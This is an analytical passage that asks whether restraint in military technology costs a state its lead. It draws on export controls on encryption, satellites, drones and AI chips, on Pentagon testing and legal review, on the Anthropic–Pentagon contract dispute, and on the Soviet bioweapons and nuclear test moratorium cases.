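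After 2000, American companies continued to supply most of the world's browsers and operating systems, and later its cloud services. Brokat filed for insolvency in 2001. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish competitor that Hoffman and colleagues had profiled, sold off its businesses over the next few years, but Israel's Check Point, which they also profiled, became a lasting success. The dot-com crash ruined many American companies too, so the failures don't show that the controls gave foreign firms no advantage. But for most of those firms, the advantage was short-lived. The controls meet the first two conditions for some products, and they fail the third.

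It is harder to say what the controls denied to America's enemies. The Cato Institute called them futile at best, because anyone abroad could download the code for strong encryption for free. A determined government or criminal could do that, but most people used whatever came with their browser, so weak export versions probably kept a lot of ordinary traffic readable for several years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers, including American ones, into using the weak keys that the controls had required for exports in the 1990s.

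### Satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped investigate Chinese launch failures, and Congress came to fear that their advice had also improved China's missiles. In March 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list back to the munitions list, where they had been until 1996. The State Department administers that list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

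An industry study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* found that the American share of the world satellite market fell by 30 percentage points in 2000, to 45 percent. It attributed most of California's $1.2 billion loss of satellite revenue that year to the new controls and warned that the United States might lose its leadership permanently.

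The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) measured the American share in several ways:

| US share of | Before 1999 | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Those launched to geostationary orbit | 72% | 66% | 62% |

Every measure fell, but the last, which leaves out satellites in low orbits, fell by only 10 points, about half the 19-point fall in the middle row. In the late 1990s the American companies Iridium and Globalstar launched dozens of satellites into low orbits for their telephone networks. Both companies went bankrupt in the telecommunications bust, and their large orders stopped. The satellites counted in the last row, which are large and expensive, give a better idea of how American manufacturers were faring against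 European ones.

The timing of revenue also weakens the case against the rule. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, points out that manufacturers' revenue is counted in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Most of the revenue for 1999 to 2001 therefore came from satellites ordered before the rule changed. Much of the revenue for 1996 to 1998 came from orders in the early 1990s, when satellites were still on the munitions list.

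New orders respond sooner than revenue, and they fit the complaint about export controls better. Via Satellite (2002) reported that in 2000 European manufacturers won more orders than American ones for the first time. It named changing export rules, growing confidence in European manufacturers and a strong euro as likely causes. But the euro fell to a record low that year, which would have helped European manufacturers by making their satellites cheaper.

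Companies that answered the Air Force survey estimated that ITAR cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about $590 million a year. Regulators had denied fewer than 1 percent of license applications, and most of the loss came from delay. The Aerospace Industries Association, cited by Breaking Defense, estimated a loss of $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, about three times as much per year.

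In a later and much larger survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), companies reported losing between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. One company turned down a Canadian customer that wanted magnets for satellites. The magnets probably weren't controlled, but the company found the rules too hard to decipher and didn't dare sell them. Such reports help show how a rule does harm, but a company can't know which sales it would have won, and it has a reason to blame the government.

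In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to advertise an "ITAR-free" satellite that supposedly contained no controlled American parts, so customers could launch it on Chinese rockets. According to The Space Review, Chinese satellite operators stopped buying satellites subject to the American rules and bought European ones instead. By 2013 Alcatel's successor had dropped the product, and American investigators had found that its most profitable version had contained American parts all along.

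By then the American share of manufacturing revenue had recovered to 69 percent. Hoffner takes this as strong evidence against the usual story, since satellites were still on the munitions list. But that figure includes satellites built for governments, so Pentagon orders could have raised it even if American companies had won back no foreign customers.

The Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded that many commercial satellites contained nothing unique to American defense companies or critical to national security. In November 2014 the government moved them back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on sales to China. Any relative loss had mostly ended by then, so the third condition isn't met. SpaceX now operates most of the world's active satellites.

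The gain to American security is uncertain. The controls probably hurt China's launch business, since almost no satellite with American parts could fly on a Chinese rocket. But China still got modern satellites by buying European ones, and in 2000 it launched the first test satellite for its own navigation system.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It dates from 1987, before armed drones mattered, but covers all uncrewed aircraft. The strictest limits apply to those that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, such as the American Reaper. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of these aircraft. China isn't a member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines.

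By 2017 the United States had sold drones that were armed or could be armed to only five countries, all in Western Europe, according to the Stimson Center. Other countries turned to China. Iraq bought at least four Chinese drones in 2015 after failing to complete a deal for American Predators, and its air force used them in more than 260 strikes against the Islamic State, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. The United Arab Emirates also bought Chinese drones after a Predator deal fell through. In 2015 the Obama administration refused to sell Jordan even the Predator XP, an unarmed model it had licensed for wider sale, according to the Middle East Institute. Jordan bought armed drones from China instead.

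American manufacturers and their supporters warned that foreign competitors would take the market, and they did. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann found in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) that 18 countries acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to one country. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made about 45 of them, China 18 and the United States 6.

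Chinese drones were often the buyers' second choice. RUSI, a British defense think tank, found that the Middle Eastern countries buying from China thought American drones were better. But China offered lower prices, faster delivery and fewer conditions on use. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale within a few years.

The refusals can't explain all of Turkey's success. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but the strictest limits don't apply to its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, because it carries only about 150 kilograms. The TB2 is also much cheaper than a Reaper, and its use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine brought it to other armies' attention. But American restraint may have helped create this competitor too. RUSI found that Turkey openly built its own drones partly to escape foreign suppliers' conditions.

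In July 2020, the Trump administration decided to treat some large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour, including the Reaper, as if they belonged to the MTCR's less restricted category. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones over the next three years. Sales should have risen if the MTCR had been the main obstacle, so price, slow approvals and caution about particular buyers must have mattered as well. This is only a partial test, because three years is a short time for arms deals.

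In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter jet exports. An official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

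The United States lost sales and influence for more than a decade because of its drone controls, which meets the first three conditions if the lead is market share. The controls didn't stop American companies from building advanced drones. The fourth condition is partly met, because countries friendly to the United States came to rely on Chinese equipment and trainers who didn't insist on particular rules for its use. The controls also failed to keep armed drones from spreading. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found in *Who's prone to drone?* that, from 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones, and they attribute the change to China's entry into the market. Refusing sales may still have protected the best American technology. For example, the United States has kept large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture them.

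### Advanced chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the controls mainly target AI rather than the chip industry, because developers need enormous numbers of chips to train the most advanced models.

Two years earlier the Boston Consulting Group had forecast that a complete ban on sales to China would cost American chip companies 37 percent of their revenue. The actual controls are much narrower, so they don't test that forecast, but Nvidia, the largest supplier, has coped well. It designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. The US government restricted that chip too in April 2025, and Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July. Its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.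 Yet its revenue from data-center computing fell by only 1 percent from the previous quarter and was 50 percent higher than a year before. Other customers wanted nearly everything Nvidia could make, so the lost sales cost it much less than they would have cost a company with spare capacity.

Nobody in China can yet replace those chips in quantity. The research group Epoch AI compared the output of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, using each company's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory for its chips as Huawei does, and it gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's total output, measured in computing power, is therefore about 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but the gap in computing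 power per gigabyte to widen to nine times. Nvidia's output would then be about 100 times Huawei's.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

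Huawei would probably trail Nvidia even without the controls, so these comparisons don't measure the controls' effect. A better measure is what China would have bought. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favors the controls, estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies have also smuggled American chips or rented time on them abroad, which they wouldn't do if domestic chips were just as good. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

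The controls have almost certainly helped Chinese chipmakers too, by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But China had subsidized its chip industry heavily since at least 2014, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. The controls also restrict chipmaking equipment, which slows these same companies.

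So far the chip controls have delayed China more than the United States. They have held back China's computing capacity, although its models remain much closer to American ones than one would expect from its chip supply. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the American advantage in computing still matters, because a country needs chips to use AI throughout its economy as well as to train models.

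On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again by requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil (Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026)). Before the rule, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in another country (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026)). Amodei had asked the government to crack down on this remote access in his September essay, Stan reported. The rule took effect three days after it was issued, while House Democrats were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted Nvidia chips (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). It closes a gap, but it also adds paperwork for customers in five countries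 that aren't its target, much as the satellite rules did for customers in Europe.

### When foreign substitutes decide the result

A substitute only has to be good enough for the buyer's purpose. Iraq needed a drone that could hit the Islamic State, and a Chinese one could do that. A company that trains frontier AI is much harder to satisfy, because any drop in chip performance raises its costs or delays its next model.

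The substitute must also be available in large enough numbers. One good encryption program can supply the whole world because copies cost almost nothing. A good Chinese chip is of limited use while Huawei can make so few. Building more factories takes years and requires equipment that the controls also cover.

On October 16, 2026, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas but not from offering access through websites and apps. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and further open-source exports would need only simplified licenses. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)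 explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Stricter limits on open models would have little effect on copies already abroad and would push foreign users toward American models.

Allies can determine whether the target of export controls can buy a substitute. Europe had satellite manufacturers and did not want to follow the American rules, so China could buy satellites from them. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment, and both restricted its export in 2023. Without those restrictions, Chinese factories could have replaced American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones.

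Even an effective export control may work only for a time. If the most important advances in AI come in the next few years, China will have to compete with far fewer chips. But if the contest lasts for decades, Chinese chipmakers will have had a large home market to themselves while they improved, and they may then compete with Nvidia worldwide, as Turkey's drone makers now compete with American ones.

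## Do testing and legal review slow weapons programs?

Unlike export controls, which are meant to slow a rival, testing weapons before using them delays only the government that does it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office, partly because he thought some of its work slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. The Pentagon has studied how much delay testing causes, but it has published far less about its legal and ethical reviews.

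### From requirement to use

A major American weapons program begins when the Army, Navy or another service writes a requirement describing what it needs. A company designs the weapon, and engineers run developmental tests to see whether the design works. The Pentagon then buys a small first batch for operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. After those tests, officials decide whether to begin full-rate production.

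Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee operational tests independently of the officials who buy weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) that program managers may see cutting or postponing a test as a reasonable way to make up lost time, because they answer for cost and schedule. DOT&E can refuse to approve a test plan, and the program pays most of the test's cost.

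Military lawyers also check that a new weapon complies with the law of war, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons under Pentagon Directive 3000.09.

### How often testing causes delay

Around 2011, program managers complained that testers added unnecessary requirements, cost and delay. DOT&E examined programs that had run late or far over budget and sorted the causes of delay into five categories: manufacturing and software problems, funding and management problems, faults found in developmental tests, faults found in operational tests, and trouble conducting the tests, such as a missing target. Most programs were delayed for several reasons.

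| | June 2011 | Late 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs studied | 40 | 67 | 115 |
| Tests revealed a fault that caused delay | 37 (93%) | 56 (84%) | 87 (76%) |
| Trouble conducting tests caused some delay | 7 (18%) | 8 (12%) | 26 (23%) |
| Trouble conducting tests was the only cause | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The earliest figures come from *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011), an Office of the Secretary of Defense memo signed by the Pentagon's top weapons buyer and its top tester, Gilmore. Gilmore reported the larger count later that year in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*. He also found that operational testing added an average of only 0.65 percent to the cost of acquiring a weapon. *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), extended the work to 115 programs that had been delayed by six months to 15 years.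 Funding or management problems affected 72 of them, and manufacturing or software problems affected 61.

The one program in the bottom row was an Army battlefield network, which was delayed a year because the unit assigned to test it had gone overseas. The 2014 study lists a longer delay for the same network and adds a second cause, so classifying delays by cause evidently took some judgment. The Navy had trouble conducting tests most often, in 16 of its 43 programs, compared with 10 of the other 72. Its tests often had to wait for ships or targets.

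DOT&E had an interest in the answer because it was judging its own work. Inside Defense reported that the 2014 study could help DOT&E's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over the office's independence. But a separate team, commissioned by the Pentagon's weapons buyers in 2011 and led by retired admiral Kathleen Paige, found no significant evidence that testers typically added cost or delay (*DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011)). That team relied on interviews with senior officials, so its conclusion is more informed opinion than measurement.

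The bigger weakness is that DOT&E chose the 115 programs because they were late. Without programs that finished on time, or programs that had less testing, the study can't show how much testing raises the chance of a delay. DOT&E also says that faults found in testing significantly lengthened the delays, but the statistics in its *FY 2014 Annual Report* give only weak support for this. If faults found in operational tests had no effect on the length of a delay, chance alone would still produce a link at least this strong about 11 percent of the time. For faults found in developmental tests, the figure was over 30 percent. Manufacturing and software problems had a much clearer link to long delays.

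DOT&E's main argument was that "fixing the deficiencies causes delays, not the testing". That is a fair defense of the testers, but it doesn't settle how much testing slows a program. Suppose a test takes three months and reveals a fault that takes two years to repair. DOT&E would attribute only three months of delay to the test, but a military that skipped it could have had the faulty weapon 27 months earlier. All 27 months count as absolute slowdown under the definition used for the other cases. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how bad the fault was and how much more it would have cost to repair later.

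A late decision on full-rate production doesn't always keep weapons from troops, either. The decision on the Reaper drone came more than seven years late without affecting deliveries. The Patriot PAC-3 air defense system failed to meet some of its main requirements in 2002 tests. Officials put off the full-rate decision for at least 15 years, but the Army kept buying missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

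In 2015, GAO, which is independent of DOT&E, asked the military services to name programs that had serious disputes with the testing office. The services had reason to complain, and they named 42 of the 454 programs DOT&E had overseen in the previous five years. GAO studied ten of the worst disputes and found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all of them, but that three had large effects on cost or schedule. In one, DOT&E wanted to fire missiles at an uncrewed ship carrying a new destroyer's defenses, which would have cost an extra $320 million to $470 million. In another, it wanted to set off explosives near the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* before the ship's first deployment, which could have delayed the deployment by one to six months. The Navy did that test in 2021, after problems with the weapons elevators and other new equipment had already delayed the ship for years.

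### The F-35

The F-35 fighter is the best-known example of building before testing. The Pentagon signed the first production contract in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then its acting head of weapons buying, called this "acquisition malpractice". Tests had found cracks in structural parts, and the tailhook had failed to catch the cable that stops a plane on a carrier. In 2013 the program estimated that repairs and changes to aircraft built before testing ended would cost about $1.7 billion.

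That is a small sum for a program that will cost more than $400 billion to buy, and early production might still have been worth it if it had given the military useful aircraft sooner, but it mostly didn't. A DOT&E briefing from about 2011 shows that planners had already cut 122 aircraft from the next five years' purchases. The first squadron was not ready until 2015, several years late. In 2017 officials were considering leaving about 100 of the early jets without the upgrades they needed for combat, because the upgrades would cost so much.

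The F-35 also supports the complaint that tests themselves take too long. Officials planned to approve full-rate production in 2019 but did not until March 2024, largely because a simulator needed for the last operational tests wasn't ready. But Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 of the aircraft by then.

### Legal review and autonomous weapons

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its members to check whether each new weapon would break international law. China has joined the treaty and the United States has not, but the Pentagon has required similar reviews since 1974. Both countries formally have the same constraint, but neither publishes enough about its reviews to show how long they take. DOT&E's five categories don't include legal review, so its studies would probably have counted any legal delay as a management problem.

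The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins, and again before troops receive them. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from this review, as are human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against fast attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but not the legal review.

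No public record shows how many weapons have gone through the senior review, or whether it has delayed or refused any of them. In 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any fully autonomous weapon was under review. In December 2024 Congress ordered yearly reports on approvals of such weapons, but the Pentagon does not have to make them public. The review may also have discouraged people from proposing some weapons, which would not appear even in a complete list of those reviewed.

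The Pentagon's Replicator program offers a little indirect evidence. In 2023 officials promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mostly drones, within two years, but had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. Press reports attributed the shortfall to unreliable systems, software trouble and slow manufacturing rather than legal review.

### Does China buy weapons five times faster?

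In 2022 Major General Cameron Holt, who oversaw contracting for the US Air Force, said that China was acquiring advanced weapons "five to six times" faster than the United States. CSIS, a think tank, repeated the figure the next year and attributed it to US government estimates. Holt published no data to support it, and it isn't clear whether he meant the time needed to develop a weapon or the number bought each year.

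If he meant development time, the figure is hard to believe. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major American weapon to reach its first useful form at just over 12 years. At five times that speed, China would take a little over two. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017, more than six years later. The American F-22 and F-35 each took between eight and nine years from first flight to service. China was faster, but not close to five times as fast, and the J-20 first used Russian engines that China later replaced. This comparison covers only fighters, so the gap could be larger for missiles or ships.

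If Holt meant quantity, China's advantage would reflect its larger orders and busier factories at least as much as its approval process. Holt was complaining about the cost and speed of American supply chains. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how much testing or legal review slows American weapons programs.

Testing meets the first of the four conditions, because it takes time and leads officials to stop and repair faults. People outside China cannot judge whether the second condition holds without knowing how long the Chinese military spends on its own tests. The third and fourth are equally uncertain. A country gains nothing by fielding a weapon first if the weapon fails, and there is little evidence of how well China's newer weapons would work in a major war, because China has not fought one since 1979.

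### Faster purchases and fewer testers

Hegseth's order cut DOT&E from 94 people to 46 and was supposed to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It also ended the office's contractor support. CBS News put the office's whole budget at about $377 million. Unnamed sources cited in Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) said the order was prompted partly by the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile shield.

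A year later, DOT&E staff told GAO that they had more programs to oversee, including some in fields they didn't know well. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 173 programs on its list in May 2025 and removed 90 after the order, though some of those had ended or merged with others. Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the list included only 15 of about 110 programs on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. These are warnings about risk, and GAO did not report any weapon failing in use because of the cuts.

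It will also be harder to find out whether testing slows weapons programs. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E had taken all its public reports off its website.

The Pentagon has also been changing how it buys weapons. A strategy it issued in November 2025 aims to get weapons to troops faster and to fit each test plan to the program's size and type. The existing fast track lets programs skip some of the usual steps if they can finish in five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 costly programs that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with technologies that weren't ready. Eight of those 18 are still on the track, and in seven of them those technologies still aren't ready. The F-15EX fighter started with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

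GAO's other examples also suggest that the worst delays begin long before operational testing. The Navy cut its new frigate program from 20 ships to two after years of changes to an unfinished design. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before its head of weapons buying recommended canceling it. In a separate December 2025 report, GAO recommended involving testers when a program is first planned and testing repeatedly as the design develops, to find faults while repairs are still cheap.

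The Pentagon now has fewer testers, so weapons should begin to arrive sooner if operational testing was a major cause of delay. It is too early to tell whether they will. The average wait grew in GAO's latest assessment, but that wait mostly reflects decisions made years before the cuts. Several reforms also began at about the same time, so it will be hard to separate their effects from those of the cuts.

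### Limits set by AI suppliers

Some limits on military technology come from the companies that sell it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they didn't want to do either, but that a supplier should not get to decide how the military lawfully uses a product.

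On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. The same day, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks and said its contract contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the supply-chain designation.

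Anthropic said that its two limits had not affected a single government mission, and Pentagon officials based their case mainly on what might happen in an emergency. Removing Claude probably caused more disruption than the limits had, since the military was already using it on classified networks. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse its own army, so if such limits did slow the American military, they would not slow China's. But the Pentagon has several suppliers, and when one refuses, it can turn to another, as Iraq turned to China for drones. One company's limits would hamper the military much only if its model were clearly better than the others, or if every supplier of a good enough model insisted on the same terms.

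## What happened when one state gave up a weapon and its rival did not?

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American program to make biological weapons, which spread disease among people, livestock or crops. About two years later, Soviet leaders secretly approved a huge expansion of their own.

### Why Nixon ended the American program

The American biological warfare program had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could spread germs across a very large area.

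The government's stated objection was that the weapons were unpredictable. Wind and sunlight affect a cloud of germs, and victims take days to fall ill. The United States could also use nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack. Some advisers added that germ weapons were cheap, so a rich country that perfected them would mostly show poorer countries how to threaten it. Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad over chemical weapons, and giving up germ weapons let him answer some of the criticism while American forces kept using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

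Nixon decided to support a treaty against biological weapons that Britain had proposed. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two governments removed the ban on research and the on-site inspections in Britain's proposal. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975 with no inspectors to check for violations.

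### What the Soviet Union built

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. Scientists used genetic engineering to make germs harder to detect and treat. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a project called Hunter tried to combine a bacterium with a virus so that an antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus.

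The weapons were less advanced than the research. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways to deliver them, but its stockpile held no genetically modified strains. Its medium bombers could reach Alaska but no other part of the continental United States, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose book is discussed in ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3*, blames central planning and secrecy, which led staff to focus on following procedures and sometimes to fake results.

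The Soviet records of the decision are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs it mainly from interviews with scientists who worked in the program but lacked the clearance to know what its leaders were thinking. Most of them credited the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. He knew Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and reportedly said nobody would give him money for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the older biological program, also needed a new argument for his weapons, because some officers thought the growing nuclear arsenal had made them unnecessary.

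Both men would have benefited from claiming that the Americans were still secretly working on germ weapons. The KGB told Soviet scientists this, and for a while American agencies encouraged the belief. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent in a deception run by the FBI and the US Army told Moscow that the American program was continuing. The White House learned of the operation in early 1971, and it ended by midyear.

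According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. There is no mention of it in the Central Committee papers that he and Zilinskas obtained, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a choice made in 1971.

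The United States stopped while the Soviet Union continued, and the resulting gap lasted about twenty years, so the case meets the first three of the four conditions. It is less clear that a continuing American program would have restrained the Soviet one. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American program, and a Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design, so more American work might have given Soviet scientists more to copy.

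The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Secrecy gave the Soviet Union a chance to surprise its enemies, but as Zilinskas points out, a weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Nobody has shown that the program won Moscow a concession or changed the outcome of a crisis. Former scientists guessed that the weapons were for use against China or against people who had survived a nuclear war. NATO countries had poor defenses against these weapons, so an attack could have killed enormous numbers of people. But the Soviet Union could already do that with nuclear weapons, and it would have risked nuclear retaliation either way.

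### The Sverdlovsk release

The only people the expanded program is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak from household interviews, autopsy notes, gravestones and a list of victims whose families received compensation.

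Investigators documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors, in a pattern that bad meat could not have produced. They mapped where 66 of the 77 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a strip about four kilometers long that ran south from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had begun reserve training at a neighboring army base on Monday, April 2. That was the only day between the start of the training and the first illness when the wind blew along the strip.

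Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the program's civilian branch, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also said hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown toward the main part of the city. That estimate seems too high, because only 1 to 2 percent of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the cloud caught anthrax. At that rate, exposing the whole city would have caused 12,000 to 24,000 cases, which would still have been one of the worst industrial accidents in history.

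The program also damaged Soviet diplomacy once the West found out. After a senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to end it. Gorbachev knew about the program but denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its three main military laboratories, so the gap may not have closed completely.

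### The nuclear test moratorium

Nuclear testing can show how quickly a country could catch up after stopping, which the biological weapons case can't because the United States never went back to making them. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31 while negotiators worked on a ban. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in early November, and then both countries stopped testing.

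Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller warned that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in underground caverns to muffle the explosions, and that American weapons laboratories would decline. No secret Soviet test from those years has been found. France, which had not joined the moratorium, set off four bombs during it.

The Soviet Union, however, secretly prepared to resume testing. Nikita Khrushchev pledged in January 1960 not to test unless Western countries did so first. Herbert Scoville of the CIA later estimated that Soviet design work had continued vigorously since 1958 and that preparations for new tests had begun in the spring of 1961, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Khrushchev announced the end of the moratorium on August 31, and the Soviet Union tested the next day. According to the foreword to Ogle's *An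 Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), it set off 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The foreword gives the largest as 63 megatons, though historians now usually say about 50.

President Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, and the first took place ten days later. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Nevada site allowed a quick start but limited the tests to low yields. Large American atmospheric tests did not resume until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet ones. The United States had dismantled most of its testing operation during the moratorium, and the foreword to Ogle's history calls the return "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

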